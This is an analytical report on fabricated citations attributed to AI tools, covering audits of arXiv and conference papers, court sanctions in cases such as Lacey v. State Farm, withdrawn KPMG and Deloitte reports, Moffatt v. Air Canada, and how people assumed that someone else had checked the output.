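Papers by larger teams had much lower rates of fake references than papers by one author or a small team. Co-authors may catch each other's errors, which would suggest that adding checkers helps. But authors who cite fake references also tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on papers with unmatched references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without them. Larger teams may have lower rates because they include someone who knows the literature, whether or not anyone checks the references.

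### False alarms in the audits

Audits of references can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no actual source. A reader then asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), the corrected version from that November, put the share of fake references at 0.14 percent, or 13 of 9,012.

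The first audit extracted its text from PDF files, which often lost the spaces between words. The program then read digital identifiers together with the text that followed, so looking them up failed. None of the 939 citations it classed as "phantoms" was fabricated. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies in the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful entries by hand.

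This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' estimate less, because extraction errors that were equally common before 2023 cancel out. İlter's corrected rate is still well below their 0.39 percent for arXiv, but 11 of the 13 fakes came from two papers, so another sample of 50 papers could easily give a different result.

Nine of the 13 faulty citations mixed details of real papers with invented details. Two had the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distorted, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. To catch the error, the reviewer would also have had to compare the authors and title.

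### Conference papers

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major peer-reviewed conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it couldn't find. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed a fake reference in 295. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 percent of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 percent). The true numbers are probably higher, because the program looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences.

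*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) applied a similar method to research on computing education. Of 464 suspicious references, 30 were definitely fake, and these appeared in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in this field, the number of fake references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Another fake reference had a real title and venue, but every author was wrong and no paper began on the page it gave.

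*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited accepted papers at four leading machine learning and computer security conferences. It counted a reference as a likely fake only if the work didn't exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. Usually, fewer than 1 percent of references were likely fakes. But papers have many references, and in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two likely fakes. Some award-winning papers also contained them.

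GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, also searched the NeurIPS 2025 papers and listed 100 confirmed fake references in 51 of them. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, it scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, so about 1 percent were affected. Fortune (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many fakes, but its share is about a fifth of the one Russinovich and colleagues found, even though they counted only papers with two or more. Much of the difference is probably due to the counting rules, since GPTZero listed only confirmed fakes that nobody had reported before, while the other audit counted likely ones.

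GPTZero and Fortune both say these references got past three or more reviewers per paper. That is true only if the references were in the version the reviewers read. Russinovich and colleagues audited the final versions, which authors prepare after acceptance, and an author may have added a fake reference at that stage. But GPTZero had earlier found 50 fakes in papers under review for another conference, ICLR 2026, so some fake references reach reviewers.

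### Court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, but not if the other side merely alleged it. At his own discretion, he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

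The total rose from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

These counts have the opposite bias to the audits of published papers, because they include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. They miss any fake citation that the judge also overlooked. Many of the errors had also passed very little review. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check a draft. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Some of these lawyers work in firms where they could assume someone had already checked the work, but the total doesn't show how many did.

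Nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI over the same period, so the total can't be turned into an error rate. It is also hard to compare with other lists. Lee (2026), for example, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 for the UK alone by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". If he is right about the cause, the decline isn't evidence that people are checking more, because a lawyer who never opens a cited case will still file fewer fake citations with a better model.

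### Incident reports

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving all kinds of AI. To find cases of over-reliance in it, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents to three language models. They defined over-reliance for the models as trusting AI too much without adequate verification or oversight, and instructed them to exclude scams, privacy violations and errors in which no human relied on the system. They counted only the 147 incidents (11 percent) that all three models classified as over-reliance.

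This selection misses any incident that nobody reported, and any whose short description leaves out what the people involved did. It also seems to miss many that it could have found. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers. The published percentages imply that the researcher agreed with 26 of the 37 the models had selected and found another 11 among the 63 they had not. If that held for the whole database, the models would have missed about 200 cases. This estimate is rough, partly because, according to the paper, half of the 100 came from the selected group, which is inconsistent with 37.

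Even a perfect selection would provide little evidence about assumed checks, because the instructions don't distinguish between people who trusted the AI, people who were too busy to check and people who thought a colleague had checked. The 11 percent is also a share of reported incidents, so it can't show how often people who use AI rely on it too much.

### Whose job it was to check

The table lists the stages that the errors in each count had passed.

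| Count | Stages passed | Whose task it was to check references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | Authors, moderators | The authors'. Moderators don't check them systematically |
| Journal articles traced from bioRxiv | Authors, preprint screening, reviewers, editors | The authors'. No one else identified |
| Conference papers | Authors, and reviewers if the reference was in the submitted version | The authors'. No one else identified |
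| Court filings | The person who filed, and any colleagues who read the draft | In US federal courts, the person who signs |
| Incident reports | Different in each case | Not classified |

Reviewers are asked to judge whether a paper's methods and conclusions are sound. Sakai and colleagues argue that reviewers can hardly spot fake references outside their own specialty in the time they have. The counts therefore show that peer review rarely removes fake references, but not that reviewers are bad at judging methods and conclusions.

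A fake reference can also survive when every reviewer checks some of the references. Suppose a paper has 40 references, about the median in Sakai and colleagues' sample, and one is fake. If three reviewers each look up five at random, each has a 12.5 percent chance of picking the fake, so the chance that all three miss it is 0.875³, or 67 percent. A program can look up all 40. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of their open-source checker at about four cents per paper in one scan, though a person would still have to check what it flags.

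Zhao and colleagues expect errors to be more common in government reports, legal filings and company documents, which have no equivalent of a citation database to check claims against. This is plausible, but an error rate for references can't be used to estimate how many growth rates in memos are wrong.

These counts also don't show what people believed. A reviewer who let a fake reference through may have assumed that the authors had looked up every entry, expected the publisher to do it later, checked five other references, or never thought about the references at all. The published paper looks the same in each case. Sakai and colleagues write that authors often "implicitly trust" references they get from Google Scholar, reference managers or AI tools, but they examined papers and didn't ask the authors. Researchers who do ask should include people who wrote or reviewed papers without fake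 references, since they may have assumed just as much and been lucky.

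## Case reports from courts, consultancies, governments and companies

Court records are one of the few places where people say why they didn't check AI output, because a lawyer who files a fake citation may have to explain it to a judge under oath. Fake references in published papers don't show what the reviewers believed.

The cases in this section fall into three grades. In a "stated assumption" case, someone involved said they had assumed the AI output had been checked. In a "missed check" case, the record shows that nobody checked the output properly, but not why. In a "silent record" case, the record doesn't show who checked the output or what anyone believed about whether it had been checked.

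### Lacey v. State Farm

In April 2025, lawyers for Jackie Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, filed a ten-page brief arguing that the insurer should hand over internal documents. It went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to manage this part of the case. Wilner looked up several of the decisions cited in the brief. One didn't seem to exist, and another didn't contain the passage quoted from it.

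A 77-page filing in California federal court, C.D. Cal. (2025), contains Wilner's sanctions order and sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

The errors began with Trent Copeland, a partner at the law firm Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial. He used Google's Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool for research, then emailed an outline to two lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief from the outline, and Ryan Keech, a partner, commented on the draft. Ellis George then finalised and filed it.

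All three said they had assumed the citations were checked, but each placed the check at a different stage. Vahedy believed that the sources in the outline he received were "true, accurate, and already cite checked". Copeland said he had assumed that a thorough citation check had been completed, and his firm added that he had expected the people drafting the brief to do it. Keech "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that Ellis George would check the citations before filing. According to Wilner, apparently nobody at either firm checked them.

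This is a stated assumption, and Vahedy's account is the most informative. He also found cases himself on Westlaw, and said he had made sure that they were valid and supported the points he cited them for. He therefore checked these but not the ones a respected colleague had sent him, though he was working on the same brief in the same week. Lack of time or a general indifference to accuracy would not easily explain that difference.

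The two firms also seem to have viewed the outline differently. Copeland called it notes and "high-level thoughts", and his firm said he had marked it as not intended to be a guide. Keech and Vahedy each said they received "what appeared to be a detailed outline of the brief". A partner's rough notes would once have looked rough, but AI tools can fill them with complete citations and quotations.

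K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools unless they had completed training on them, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. This safeguard didn't help because the AI research came from outside the firm, in an email from a trusted colleague. Rules can also fail inside a firm. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in which opposing lawyers found errors. The firm had AI policies, but they "were not followed".

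### What happened after the first warning

Shortly after 4 pm on the day Lacey's lawyers filed the brief, Wilner emailed them about the two citations he couldn't confirm. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Vahedy wrote in the covering email that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

Keech later explained that by then it was obvious that "whatever cite check had been performed had issues", but that he was confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had found. He still assumed that someone had checked the citations but missed two errors. If nobody had checked, the two errors were a sample of a much larger problem, and every citation in the outline needed looking up. Asking Copeland where the citations came from would have settled whether anyone had checked them.

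Wilner then ordered Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy all said they had done so, and their three lists of corrections are nearly identical. All three lists include the same Ohio case as a replacement for one of the fakes, with its volume number given as 9 instead of 91. Copeland said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the checks weren't independent. The error is trivial compared with an invented case, but three lawyers with good reason to be careful missed it.

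The three statements may not be fully reliable, because the lawyers wrote them after being caught, while facing sanctions, and assuming that somebody had checked is easier to forgive than not caring. But they made the statements under oath, Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them, and all three also admitted fault. Copeland, for example, said he had known about the California State Bar's guidance on AI and should have warned the others.

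### A double-check that two sets of lawyers expected

In a similar case in Nevada, lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, represented a woman suing several brothels. They worked with a local lawyer, Jason Guinasso, who used AI to help write a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the judge's sanctions order at length. Masnick is a harsh critic of NCOSE, so the quotations are more useful than his commentary.

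The motion misdescribed some cases and cited sources that didn't exist. One of the defendants, Bistro, pointed this out in detail. The plaintiff's lawyers called the complaints quibbling and filed a reply that contained misquotations. Bistro objected again, and about a month later the lawyers filed corrected versions.

In his headline, Masnick says the corrected motion had "more fake cases", but according to his longest extract from the order, it still had two critical errors: it cited one case that doesn't exist and another for a point that case never addresses. Both citations supported a central argument, that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is automatically void. The plaintiff's new local lawyer later admitted that he could find no such rule in Nevada law.

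Guinasso and Hirsch, an NCOSE lawyer, both said that the NCOSE lawyers, six of whom were working on the case, were supposed to double-check Guinasso's citations. The NCOSE lawyers admitted that they had been asked to review the draft reply, which mentioned that Bistro was challenging citations, but Hirsch told the judge that they hadn't read Bistro's brief.

This is a missed check. It comes close to a stated assumption, because Guinasso seems to have expected somebody to check after him. But the quoted passages cover whose job the check was and don't include a statement that anyone believed it had been done. They also don't explain why six lawyers left the citations alone. Each may have thought that Guinasso had checked his own work or that one of the other five would check it, or they may have been busy.

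### KPMG's report on agentic AI

Consultancies rarely have to explain themselves under oath, so their cases leave much less evidence about what people believed. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies serve customers with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had paraphrased titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

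GPTZero sells the tool it used, and admits that the tool flags some genuine citations. It also counts a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, which is stricter than many readers would be. But its staff reviewed the citations by hand, and the *Financial Times* verified the faults, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about them, as The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes. KPMG then withdrew the report, according to Techedt's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*.

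GPTZero also judged whether 33 of the sources supported the claims attached to them. It labelled 12 as supporting the claims, seven as partly supporting them and 14 as not supporting them. For example, the KPMG report described an Austrian electricity company using AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The closest source was a press release about the company's investment in a Swedish startup, which didn't mention agents or appliances.

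Citation accuracy was a poor guide to whether a source supported its claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, and 11 of the 12 sources that did support their claims had faulty citations. Reviewers had to read the sources to find the false claims, because if they had only confirmed that each source existed, they would have passed some false claims and rejected some true ones.

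GPTZero suspects, based on the errors, that no human at KPMG double-checked the citations, claims or sources. But someone may have checked a few and missed the rest, or reviewed the report only for style and tone, as the manager did with the memo. The extent of AI involvement is also unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

### Two government documents

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, and published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed words to a court judgment that didn't contain them. One clue was a book credited to a professor whose work he knew. According to Associated Press reports that October, Deloitte agreed to a partial refund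 and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed.

The public accounts of this case also don't show whether officials assumed that Deloitte had checked its footnotes. Officials who receive an expensive review from a large firm have good reason to assume this. The accounts don't show what Deloitte's own reviewers looked at either. Rudge caught the error because he knew the field, and the refund doesn't show whether anyone in the department knew it as well.

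South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 after the news site News24 reported that some of its academic references were fictitious. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. He didn't explain why the people who drafted and approved the document had failed to verify the citations. They may have relied on each other, as Lacey's lawyers did, but nothing he said confirms that.

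### A customer and an airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

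Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. To win, Moffatt had to show, among other things, that it had been reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on another page of its website. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way to know which part was right. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the fares.

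It is reasonable to hold a company responsible for its answers, as the ruling did, and still advise customers to click the link. If opening the link and reading the policy had taken Moffatt a minute, worth perhaps 50 cents, checking would have been worthwhile at any error rate above about 1 in 1,300.

Moffatt consulted a second source by phoning an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking. The call was about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying late. A customer could come away from such a call believing that the airline had confirmed the whole plan when it had confirmed only the size of the discount.

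Moffatt told the tribunal that they had relied on the chatbot to be accurate. The record doesn't show whether Moffatt thought staff had checked its answers, and nobody seems to have asked. It also isn't clear that the case involves generative AI. The conversation took place about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. If the chatbot used prewritten responses, an employee may well have approved the wrong answer.

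### How an invented disease gained sources

An error can also seem independently confirmed when people and machines repeat it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this by inventing an eye condition, "bixonimania", and posting two fake papers about it online in 2024. They contained obvious signs of a hoax, including a statement that the whole paper was made up. According to a 2026 report in *Nature*, several leading chatbots were soon describing bixonimania as a real condition. Other researchers later cited one of the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal retracted after *Nature* asked about it.

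Before the retraction, a patient who searched for the name could have found a paper, a chatbot's explanation and a peer-reviewed article. As with the copies of the 11 percent growth rate, their agreement added almost no evidence, because the chatbots and the article had drawn on the same fake papers. The article was perhaps the most misleading, because readers expect authors to have read what they cite, and anyone who read these papers carefully would have seen that they were fake.

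The chatbots of 2024 are out of date, and current models may be better at noticing when a paper is labelled as made up. The episode also doesn't show what the citing authors believed. They may have taken the reference from an AI tool, copied it from elsewhere, or skimmed the paper without noticing the joke.

KPMG's report spread in a similar way, without anyone intending it. GPTZero found its claims in three trade publications, a major Czech newspaper and answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder. The term is slightly misleading, since a chatbot that accurately repeats a false claim from KPMG hasn't invented anything. A user who opens the source will find that KPMG did make the claim, and may not check any further. Withdrawing the report also doesn't remove its claims from the places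 that repeated them.

### Where responsibility fell

Wilner rejected K&L Gates's argument that it deserved no sanctions because it had no reason to doubt its trusted co-counsel and hadn't signed or filed the brief. He criticised Copeland for sending colleagues AI-generated research without telling them its source, which "realistically put those professionals in harm's way". But he also found the K&L Gates lawyers' conduct "deeply troubling", because they hadn't checked the research and had then filed a second version that still contained errors.

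Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them and rejected the briefs. He called the episode a "collective debacle" but didn't penalise any lawyer individually. He also denied the motion for the documents Lacey wanted, although he wrote that Lacey was "clearly not at fault".

In the Nevada case, Guinasso accepted the blame and the plaintiff asked the judge to sanction only him. The judge refused because the NCOSE lawyers had some responsibility for checking and Bistro had warned them. He struck the filings, denied the motion, and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

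In both cases the liability was joint and several, so the other side can collect the full amount from either firm. Firms have less incentive to check when they expect to share the blame, and this rule may restore some of it, though a firm that pays everything may later recover part of the money from the other. It is less clear how much the rule affects a busy associate, who pays nothing personally.

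American federal courts generally treat a lawyer's signature on a filing as a promise that somebody made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In the official summary of the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the violation is the lawyers' "signing and filing of briefs" that contained fabrications. On this view, it makes little difference whether the errors came from AI or a careless assistant. A lawyer who believed a colleague had checked the filing may receive a lighter penalty but is still responsible for the check.

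The table compares the six main cases. It leaves out bixonimania, where the error was planted.

| Case | What people said about checking | Grade | Who found the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey v. State Farm | All three lawyers had assumed a check | Stated assumption | The special master | Both firms paid, and the client lost the motion |
| NCOSE filing | NCOSE lawyers were supposed to double-check | Missed check | The opposing party | NCOSE and the local firm owe legal fees |
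| KPMG report | Nothing on record | Silent record | GPTZero | KPMG withdrew the report |
| Deloitte review | Nothing on record | Silent record | An academic | Partial refund |
| South African draft policy | The minister thought verification had failed | Missed check | Journalists | The minister withdrew the draft |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The customer relied on the chatbot's accuracy | Silent record | The customer, when the airline refused the refund | The airline paid |

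Moffatt is the only person in the table whom a decision-maker explicitly excused for not checking. It seems fair to treat Moffatt differently from the lawyers. Lacey's lawyers had access to a legal database, training in how to use it and a professional duty to do so, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own rules. The client in the memo example would fall somewhere in between. A business that pays consultants for research can reasonably expect them to have done it, but it can also easily look up one number before signing a ten-year lease.

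### What the cases can't show about frequency

One stated assumption among six cases doesn't mean that assumed checks cause one in six failures. Whether a case gets that grade depends heavily on whether someone asked the people involved to explain what happened. Wilner ordered Lacey's lawyers to explain under oath how the citations got into the brief and who was responsible. If someone had asked KPMG's staff or the South African officials the same question, they might have given similar answers or quite different ones.

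Explanations given under pressure can also be false. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the lawyers blamed nonexistent cases on human error, and the Ninth Circuit found that they had knowingly or recklessly made false statements. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes a Ninth Circuit panel's warning that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". The warning may make lawyers who read it more honest about using AI, but they will still have reason to say they thought a colleague had checked.

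Some reported cases may not have involved AI. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court didn't expressly find that they had used generative AI.

Errors are also unusually likely to come to light in court, because an opponent gains from finding them. Most office memos have no opponent reading them. In an Oregon appeal that Barago describes, the court ordered one side's lawyers to pay just over $8,000 for the other side's work in responding to a faulty brief and the inquiry that followed. Even in court, catching an error can depend on luck. Wilner at first noticed two of about nine faulty citations, and wrote that the fake authorities had persuaded, or at least intrigued,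 him before he tried to look them up. He nearly included them in an order, which would have given later readers a judge's authority for believing them.

Case reports also leave out the occasions when relying on a colleague worked. Keech had worked with Copeland's firm for years, and the lawyers said nothing like this had happened before in any of their matters. They had presumably accepted many of each other's citations without looking them up, and most of those citations were probably right. Without those numbers, nobody can tell from the Lacey case how risky the habit was before Copeland began using AI, or how much riskier it became afterwards.
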